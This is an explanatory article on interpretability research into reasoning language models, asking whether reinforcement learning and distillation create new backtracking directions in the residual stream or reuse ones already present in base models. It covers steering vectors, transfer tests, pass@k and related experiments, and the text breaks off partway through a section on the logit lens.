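# Does Reasoning Training Create New Behavior Directions or Reuse Existing Ones?

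## What it would mean to create or reuse a behavior direction

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reasoning models check intermediate results (verification), set subgoals, and abandon one line of reasoning for another (backtracking) far more often than the models they were trained from. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, disagree about where these behaviors come from. Training might build something new in the network, or it might teach the network to use something it had already learned from text.

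The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It shows a model partway through training trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a quartic equation, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. The word "wait" hardly ever appeared in the model's reasoning early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked in use after step 8,000.

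Part of that spike in "wait" may come from a change in the length limit. At about step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the answers immediately grew longer. But reasoning models and ordinary ones also differ in another study. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave 100 tasks to five reasoning models and five ordinary ones and had GPT-4o label every sentence. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4, and a larger share of their sentences backtracked or expressed uncertainty. Four of the five ordinary models had already been trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning), so this was not strictly a comparison with base models.

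### How the models are made

In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in this data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code exposed the model to a lot of worked reasoning. As a check, they also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise accuracy without traces from earlier reasoning models in the pretraining data, but they did not measure backtracking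 in this check.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the purest case, because RL was the only training it received after pretraining. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A set of fixed rules scored each answer for a correct result and for keeping the reasoning inside the required tags. Each answer then received an "advantage", which is its reward r relative to the rest of its group:

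$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the format score). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in right answers more likely and the tokens in wrong answers less likely. Nobody shows the model how to backtrack, but the update favors backtracking if it occurs more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

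RL can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally, because when all 16 attempts at a problem fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. This is a reason to expect reuse before looking inside any model, but a weak one, because many small shifts can add up to something the base model would practically never have produced. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

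In distillation, a student model learns to predict, token by token, reasoning traces written by a stronger teacher model. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 training examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces written by an RL-trained checkpoint and filtered for correct answers. The team then trained open Qwen and Llama models on the whole set for two to three passes, with no RL stage. Wherever the teacher wrote "Wait", training directly pushed the student to write "Wait" in the same place, even if it would never have done so on its own. This makes it easier for distillation to give the student habits it didn't already have.

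The resulting DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are popular with interpretability researchers, partly because they have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. Findings about these models are evidence about distillation, because DeepSeek used RL to train the teacher but not the students. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reuses a direction from Llama-3.1-8B, that shows how a student absorbed a teacher's text, but it is only indirect evidence about what RL did to DeepSeek-V3-Base. The two methods can also produce different results from the same base model. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after Guo and colleagues trained it with large-scale RL, and 72.6% after distillation.

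Researchers need models trained by RL straight from a base model to get direct evidence about RL. One example is Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained from Qwen2.5 base models. Many other reasoning models combine RL with supervised training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes supervised training followed by RL as the dominant recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of each. Distilled models also have different starting points. The 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama began from a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the 70-billion-parameter one began from an instruction-tuned model.

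### Directions and steering vectors

All these models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer uses the list to compute an update and adds that update to the list. The model uses the final list to predict the next token. Researchers call these internal values activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the list has 1,536 entries, so the activations at a given position and layer are a point in a 1,536-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which some property seems to increase.

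Researchers can test whether a direction matters by shifting a model's activations along it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs a model on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The difference, called a steering vector, is then added to the model's activations while it writes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over many pairs of prompts to reduce noise. A chat model praised the idea of eating only dessert at every meal when they added their sycophancy vector, and advised against the diet when they subtracted it. Larger multiples of the vectors degraded the text.

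For backtracking there are no neat pairs of prompts, so researchers sort passages of reasoning into a set D₊ that shows the behavior and a set D₋ that does not, and take the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Here a(p) is the activation recorded on passage p at a chosen layer. For example, in a residual stream with only two entries, three backtracking passages might give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), whose mean is (4, 2). Three other passages might give (1, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), whose mean is (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the vector v = (2, 0). Its second entry is zero because that entry has the same average in both sets, even though it varies within each. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where the multiplier α sets the strength. With α = 1.5, the activation (1, 3) becomes (4,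 3).

Often D₋ is the whole dataset, including the backtracking passages. In the example, the mean of all six passages is (3, 2), so the vector becomes (1, 0), which has the same direction and half the length. In general, if a fraction q of the passages backtrack, subtracting the overall mean multiplies the vector by 1 − q, which is a small change when backtracking is rare. The change in length hardly matters in practice because researchers choose the steering strength separately. Venhoff and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to the length of the average activation at the layer.

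A difference of means is correlational. It picks up whatever separates the two sets, which could be the word "Wait" itself, the stage of the solution, or a tone of doubt. Only adding the vector shows whether the model's behavior depends on it. Another method is to optimize the vector until it produces the wanted output. An optimized vector is more likely to have an effect, but optimization can also more easily find a direction that the model does not normally use.

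Researchers can extract a backtracking vector from a base model even if the base model never backtracks, by feeding it the reasoning model's traces and recording its activations as it processes them. A vector from a base model can therefore reflect something that the model represents when processing text from other sources but never uses when generating its own.

### Four hypotheses about what training changes

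Suppose some vector makes a reasoning model backtrack. The new-direction hypothesis is that training created the underlying representation. The base model would have had no internal signal for, say, "this approach is failing", so training would have had to build both that signal and the mechanism that responds to it.

But a base model probably already carries such a signal. It learned to predict text in which arguments go wrong and people correct themselves, and detecting a problem in an argument helps predict what comes next. If reasoning training reuses an existing direction, it leaves the signal mostly unchanged and changes what later layers do with it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) defends this hypothesis for one distilled model.

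The timing hypothesis is that the base model can already carry out the behavior and training teaches it when to do so. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) distinguish "mechanisms", which are individual operations such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal, from "heuristics", which determine when to use each mechanism. They argue that RL mostly teaches heuristics, while distillation also changes the mechanisms.

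The least substantial possibility is that training changed only surface features, such as the format of answers or the words that open a sentence. The model would then write "Wait" and carry on as it would have anyway. This possibility matters because several studies detect backtracking by counting words. DeepSeek's list of ten reflective words includes "but" and "however", which are common in all sorts of prose.

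A toy model clarifies how these hypotheses differ. Let s be the strength of a signal along some direction at a given token, and let g be the weight that later layers give to that signal. Suppose the model backtracks whenever g × s passes a threshold.

- If training created a new direction, the base model has no s.
- If training found a new use for an old direction, the base model has s, but its g is near zero.
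- If training changed only the timing, g is already large in the base model, and training altered the conditions under which s rises.
- If the change is on the surface, training raised the probability of the word "Wait", and neither s nor g comes into it.

A real network could fit more than one of these four accounts, since it could inherit one signal, build another, and use both. Venhoff and colleagues also mention the idea that reasoning models benefit simply from the extra computation they get by writing more before answering. This would explain why long answers are more often correct, and it is compatible with any of the four accounts of how the model came to write them.

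Evidence from earlier kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) favored reuse. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that in small synthetic models, fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined the 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. In three fine-tuned versions of the model, the same heads still delivered 88% to 97% of the version's accuracy, although the two versions tuned on arithmetic also used extra heads.

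### The two-by-two transfer test

Researchers can distinguish the hypotheses by moving vectors between models. They extract one vector from the base model and one from the reasoning model, then add each vector to each model, which gives four combinations. The table lists what each hypothesis predicts in its pure form.

| Hypothesis | Base vector in base model | Base vector in reasoning model | Reasoning vector in base model | Reasoning vector in reasoning model |
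|---|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | No effect | No effect | No effect | Backtracking |
| New use of an old direction | No effect | Backtracking | No effect | Backtracking |
| Timing of an existing behavior | Backtracking | Backtracking | Backtracking | Backtracking |
| Surface change | More "Wait", no real revision | More "Wait", no real revision | More "Wait", no real revision | More "Wait", no real revision |

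Adding the reasoning model's vector to the reasoning model mainly confirms that the extraction worked. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model is the informative test for a new direction. If that vector induces backtracking, the base model already represented something relevant. Steering the base model then helps show whether training created a new use for that representation or changed when the model backtracks, because a model that can already backtrack should do so when steered. Counting how often "Wait" appears can't distinguish a change in timing from a surface change, so someone has to check what follows the word or whether the answers improve. It also helps to check whether the vector does more than raise the score of "Wait" in the model's output vocabulary.

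Ward and colleagues ran all four combinations on Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and the results matched the pattern expected from a new use of an old direction. However, a transfer can fail just because the strength or the layer is wrong, and it can succeed by forcing a model into a state it never reaches on its own.

Reviewers have sometimes conflated new use with timing. Hu and colleagues conclude from the literature that base models already have the reasoning abilities and that RL-trained models learn when to activate them. The work they review includes the Ward experiment, which fits that conclusion badly. Its base model did not backtrack when steered with either vector, although timing predicts that it would, and its reasoning model was trained by distillation rather than RL.

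### Gap recovery

The transfer test asks whether a push can produce a behavior. Timing makes a further claim, that producing the behavior at the right moments accounts for the better answers. To test this, researchers steer a base model at selected moments and measure how much of the reasoning model's advantage it gains. The measure is gap recovery:

$$\text{gap recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning-model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

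A value of 0% means that steering did not help, and 100% means that the steered base model matched the reasoning model. In experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.9% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B with RL, solved 87.6%, and the steered base model solved 75.7%. Steering therefore closed 11.8 points of the 23.7-point gap, or about 50%.

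The measure can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. On another set of mathematics problems, steering lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2% to 26.6%. Its distilled counterpart scored 95.8%, so the recovery was −5.5%. On the same problems, the steered Qwen2.5-0.5B scored slightly higher than its RL-trained counterpart, for a recovery of 107%.

These percentages depend heavily on the size of the gap. The 107% corresponds to a gain of 10.4 points, across a gap of less than 10. The same gain would have closed only about 16% of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, which is more than 65 points wide. The same caution applies when comparing the averages from Venhoff and colleagues, about 76% for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could mean either that distillation changed the mechanisms or that their method failed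 to find good vectors. High recovery is ambiguous too, since accuracy also rises if steering merely gets a base model to finish its solution and state the answer in the expected form.

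## What base models already do before reasoning training

If training mainly changes when a model backtracks, base models should already be able to notice mistakes and repair them. Researchers can look for this ability in the models' outputs, without access to their activations.

### Correcting errors during pretraining

Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, looked for the ability during pretraining. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developer released checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in pretraining. They tested 40 checkpoints from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens.

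Models seldom reflect when answering ordinary test questions, so the team gave them solutions that already contained mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, they had DeepSeek-V3 turn each worked solution into a short Python program and then introduce an error in one of seven ways, such as multiplying a starting quantity, altering the last calculation or dropping a step. They converted the altered program back into prose and kept it only if the final answer had changed. This produced 9,070 flawed solutions to 1,319 problems. Five other datasets covered logic, code, trivia and a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. They gave each checkpoint the question, the flawed solution and the word "Wait," and had it continue from there.

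Across six datasets and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint reached the right answer at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations. One right answer is a low bar for a dataset with thousands of items, especially as it counted even if the model never mentioned the mistake. Stronger evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. On GSM8K, the share of responses that explicitly pointed out an error rose just as steadily. The 7-billion-parameter model was already writing "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" after 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its pretraining.

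Checkpoints were worse at correcting their own errors. The team kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and gave each checkpoint its own wrong solution followed by "Wait,". At least one correction occurred in 154 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. As pretraining went on, the checkpoints pointed out errors more often on all six datasets, but their accuracy improved much less reliably (the correlation on GSM8K was only 0.26), so pointing out an error seems easier to learn than correcting it.

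Shah and colleagues also varied the cue. On the cleaned-up GSM8K, they compared "Wait," with no cue at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," fell between the other two, and a simple mixture described it well:

$$a_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot a_{\text{told}} + (1 - e) \cdot a_{\text{none}}$$

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly pointed out an error, a_told is the accuracy after the outright admission, and a_none is the accuracy with no cue. Once "Wait," had led a checkpoint to look for a mistake, it did about as well as it did after the outright admission. This fits the timing hypothesis, since the checkpoints could already correct errors when cued. But the experimenters chose when to give the cue, knowing that the solution was wrong, while a model that reasons on its own has to produce the cue itself.

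### Reflection without a cue

Base models sometimes reflect on their own reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found a fair amount of self-reflection in its responses. Partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, for example, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." So the "aha moment" reported in DeepSeek-R1-Zero had precedents in its base model, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often.

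Such moments are hard to count. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their keyword list because it gave too many false positives. They searched for 15 phrases that were more specific, such as "recheck" and "think again", and cross-checked the matches with GPT-4o-mini. Even "check again" could be a false positive, because one response used it only to describe trying the next number in a sequence.

The evidence is also stronger for some base models than for others. Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a prompt format that told them to, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the models' pretraining data included questions joined to answers. Reflection in Qwen2.5 may therefore come from data that already resembled reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without such a format, so it was the closest to a pure predictor of text, but DeepSeek has acknowledged that the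 model's pretraining data also contained model-written answers.

### Which base models gain most from reinforcement learning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether these habits affect what RL can achieve. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same RL training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

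Before RL, Qwen already did four things much more often than Llama: it verified results, backtracked, set subgoals, and worked backward from the target. To test whether this explained the difference, the team gave Llama a little supervised training before RL ("priming") on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did equally well when all the priming solutions were wrong. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so longer responses alone did not help.

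In another version of the experiment, the team continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that Qwen2.5-32B had selected for the four behaviors and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After RL, this Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control model, trained on the same amount of text in the same format but with few of the behaviors, improved only a little. The control was needed because mathematical text can help by itself. Liu and colleagues found that RL raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on five mathematics tests from 3.3% to only 6.8%, but it raised the score of a version with extra pretraining on mathematical questions and answers from 0.1% to 20.7%.

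The Countdown results suggest that RL amplifies habits a model already has. In the Llama model primed with all four habits, backtracking and verification became more frequent during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became less frequent. Llama learned these habits from text written by another model, a small-scale form of distillation. The experiment doesn't settle whether priming created new abilities or drew out ones that the model had from pretraining but wasn't using. Priming with wrong solutions also worked, which slightly favors the second explanation, because the examples evidently taught a way of working more than the answers. But the comparison covers only two small models and one puzzle.

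### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

A base model might reach a correct solution so rarely that a single attempt gives no hint of it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice they draw n samples, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

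$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

RL can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each on 5% of attempts. After RL, the model solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, while its pass@100 falls from over 99% to 50%.

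Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one of their training runs, 450 steps of RL raised the share of training problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently without adding new ones.

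The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Training on a stronger teacher's traces evidently let the student reach solutions that the base model had not found by repeated sampling.

"Without adding new ones" is a little too strong for RL. At large k, the RL-trained model often scores only slightly below the base model, and sometimes it scores higher. For example, after 150 steps, the model's pass@256 on MATH500 was 97.2%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. In a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's solutions, but they measured this on only two problems.

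A more serious objection is that a right answer can come from bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could easily guess the right one in a thousand attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model judged the reasoning several times per attempt. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024, although the base model had caught up on ordinary pass@k.

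Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some solutions by hand. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found at least one correct chain of thought for five out of six, leaving aside one ambiguous case. But one response they print as correct shows how hard it is to judge whether a chain of thought is correct. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Qwen2.5-7B gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, tries again, hits a contradiction, and reaches the right answer, 73, on its third approach. This is real backtracking by a base model, but the third approach contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905.

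The results of Wen and colleagues have weaknesses too. The advantage was less apparent on two easier tests and absent on a third, Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The judge is a small reasoning model, which may prefer solutions in the style of other reasoning models. They also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers improves reasoning, and it describes amplification. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives a right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the expected advantages are

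$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct reasoning}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a base model reasons correctly in a fraction p = 0.2 of its attempts. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α = 0.9, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β = 0.1. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of about +1.46, and flawed reasoning about −0.36. RL therefore favors correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning for the update to strengthen.

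*ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, raises a different objection. It reports that reasoning patterns absent from the starting model emerged after longer training, though it acknowledges some loss in pass@k. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it attributes the negative results to earlier experiments staying within one domain, such as mathematics, and stopping before real exploration could begin. The run by Yue and colleagues lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But pass@256 kept falling over those 450 steps, so any expansion would have to begin later or depend on more varied problems.

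### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The latest evidence supports Yue and colleagues' findings on standard RL, but not the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of them already instruction-tuned or distilled. Standard RL lowered their average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this result to problems just beyond the models' reach, from which the models learn nothing because every attempt fails.

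They addressed this by giving the model a little help on those problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 10 problems that the model had solved only after many attempts and 10 that it had not solved reliably within the 256. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran RL. Average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above that of the starting models. This shows that training that includes RL can expand the set of problems a model solves. But the new solutions came from the teacher's text, so the result is poor evidence that RL alone can create them.

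Hu and colleagues reconcile the conflicting results in another way. In synthetic tasks, RL extended what a model could do when supervised training had first taught it the basic skills separately, but not when that training had used complete solutions. RL may therefore combine existing skills in new ways. These combinations would count as new by pass@k, even though they involve no new basic operation.

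Pass@k also cannot distinguish an absent ability from a rare one. If the base model would produce a solution once in a million attempts, a test at k = 1,024 will almost always miss it, just as if the model could never produce it. Pass@k also reveals little about backtracking because it scores answers. A base model can solve a problem without backtracking, and RL training can make a model backtrack more without enabling it to solve anything new.

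### Writing "Wait" and checking the work

The word "Wait" is an unreliable sign of checking. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) prevented two distilled models from using such words by setting the probability of completing any word on a list to zero at each step. The list included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", along with very common words such as "I" and "we".

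Banning these reflection words raised accuracy on some tests and lowered it on others, whereas accuracy should have dropped on all of them if the words were essential. The 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model improved from 63.7% to 66.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 21.6% to 23.4% on AIME 2024, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse on both mathematics tests, dropping from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME. Banning random words gave lower scores than banning the reflection words, so arbitrary disruption of the text does not explain the gains.

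The gains may come partly from the limit of 4,096 tokens per response, since a model that uses fewer tokens to reconsider its work is more likely to finish. Liu and colleagues found that the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 with about 3,000 tokens and 33.3% with about 8,000.

Checking often continued without reflective phrases. GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge, still labeled a large share of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses as containing verification or revision. In one response, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and changed its answer. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar develop during RL. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks in Countdown, noting for example that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target. A count of reflective phrases would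 have recorded this change as less checking.

Reflective words can also appear without improving the answer. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. For nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may be more common in attempts that are going badly, which would hide some of its benefit. But Hu and colleagues also cite work in which reflection mostly confirmed an answer the model had already reached and rarely changed it.

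This seems to conflict with the OLMo-2 experiments, where adding "Wait," raised accuracy, but every solution in those experiments contained an error. When a reasoning model writes "Wait" after a correct step, there is no error to fix, and the model may abandon the right answer. How much a check helps therefore depends on when it comes. RL could plausibly improve this timing, but an increase in reflection is not enough to show that a model has learned when to check.

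Yu and colleagues conclude that the words mainly affect the surface of the reasoning, but acknowledge that their experiments do not reveal the underlying mechanism. They tested only distilled models, so their conclusion may not hold for models trained by RL alone.

### The same behavior from a different cause

Most of the models in these studies have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. All of them, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base, are far behind the best models of late 2026. A limit on what RL adds to Qwen2.5-7B in a few hundred steps may not apply to models trained with far more RL on far more varied tasks.

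Even for the small models, similar outputs can have different internal causes. When an OLMo-2 checkpoint corrects a solution after "Wait,", it may be responding to the word itself, since a correction usually follows that word in ordinary text. A reasoning model has to write the word first, perhaps in response to an internal signal that the last step looks wrong. Both models would write much the same text, so finding out whether the same direction produced it would require comparing their activations.

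## Extracting a backtracking vector and testing it in both models

To compare the activations of two models, researchers first need a backtracking direction. Venhoff and colleagues looked for one in three distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models worked through 500 tasks, from probability problems to lateral-thinking puzzles, and GPT-4o divided their reasoning into passages under six labels: initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking. One sample riddle asks what has cities but no houses. The response considers a city without residential buildings, then continues "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", and GPT-4o labeled that sentence as backtracking. (The answer is a map.)

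The team computed a difference-of-means vector for each behavior at every layer. They included the token just before each passage, to catch the moment when the model switches to the behavior. To choose a layer, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of adding a vector u to an activation a without rerunning the model each time:

$$\Delta L \approx u \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

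Here L measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. The estimates peaked in the middle layers, and the team chose layer 12 of 32 for the distilled Llama model. They avoided its earliest layers, where the vectors closely resembled the encodings of particular tokens and would probably have pushed the model toward words more than behaviors.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Most of the behaviors had clearly different directions, but the directions for backtracking and uncertainty were moderately similar. This experiment tests only one of the four combinations in the two-by-two test, the reasoning model's vector in the reasoning model.

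### Recording the signal before the word

Ward and colleagues filled in all four cells for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They built their vectors in five steps:

1. They had Claude write 300 prompts in ten categories.
2. The distilled model wrote a reasoning trace for each prompt.
3. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the model backtracked, which were fewer than 2% of the total.
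4. The researchers ran both models on these same traces and recorded the residual stream at layer 10.
5. For each model, they averaged the activations shortly before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

In the last step, Ward and colleagues used activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking passage, whereas the earlier method mostly used activations from the passage itself. This window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. In the trace "So that gives a total of about 43 apples for the group. Wait, ...", it would cover roughly "So that gives a total of". Activations in a transformer depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so those in the window cannot reflect the later "Wait". If a vector from this window triggers backtracking, it probably reflects something that leads up to the decision to backtrack.

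Ward and colleagues tried many positions and steering strengths on the distilled model and chose this early window because it worked best, including better than activations from the backtrack itself. They also computed vectors at all 32 layers and found that those from around layer 10 had the strongest effect on the distilled model. Because they tuned these settings for the distilled model, a success there is a best case, and a failure in the base model is a little less informative.

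### The four results

The team then steered each model with each vector and measured the share of words in its output that were "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the vector | Effect on Llama-3.1-8B | Effect on the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

In the distilled model, the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically be nearly perpendicular, with a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But some similarity was expected, because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and both models processed the same text. The steering result is therefore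 better evidence of a shared representation than the similarity is.

These results match the predictions for distillation giving an existing direction a new use. The base model already represents something that can trigger backtracking in its distilled version, but steering the base model along the same direction does not make it backtrack. If distillation had changed only when the model backtracks, this steering should have worked in the base model too. In a LessWrong summary, Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the direction as a concept "upstream of backtracking" that the base model represents but only the reasoning model uses for backtracking.

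So the experiment shows neither that Llama-3.1-8B can backtrack on command nor that it lacks the ability altogether. In the OLMo-2 experiments, base models often corrected a flawed solution after the researchers wrote "Wait," for them. Ward and colleagues supplied only the internal signal, so the model had to produce the word itself. A base model could be fairly good at continuing after "Wait" but have no link from the signal to the word. Distillation would then have had to build mainly that link.

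### Ruling out simpler explanations

Any large enough change to a model's activations might disrupt its reasoning and make it start again. Ward and colleagues therefore tried five other interventions on the distilled model: adding the average activation, adding random Gaussian noise, scaling up the existing activations, and adding vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. The backtracking vector increased the use of "Wait" substantially more than any of these did.

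However, noise also made "Wait" more common, and the text stayed coherent. The researchers describe this effect as small compared with the vector's and don't explain it. The noise may cause mistakes that the distilled model then catches, or the model may write "Wait" so readily that many kinds of disturbance trigger it. Either way, part of the vector's effect could come from disturbing the model rather than from the vector's direction.

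The vector might also take a shortcut by directly raising the score of "Wait" in the output. To check this, the team used a technique called the logit lens. They multiplied the vector v by W_U, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and averaged the scores over the set B of tokens containing "wait" or "but":

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} (W_U v)_i$$

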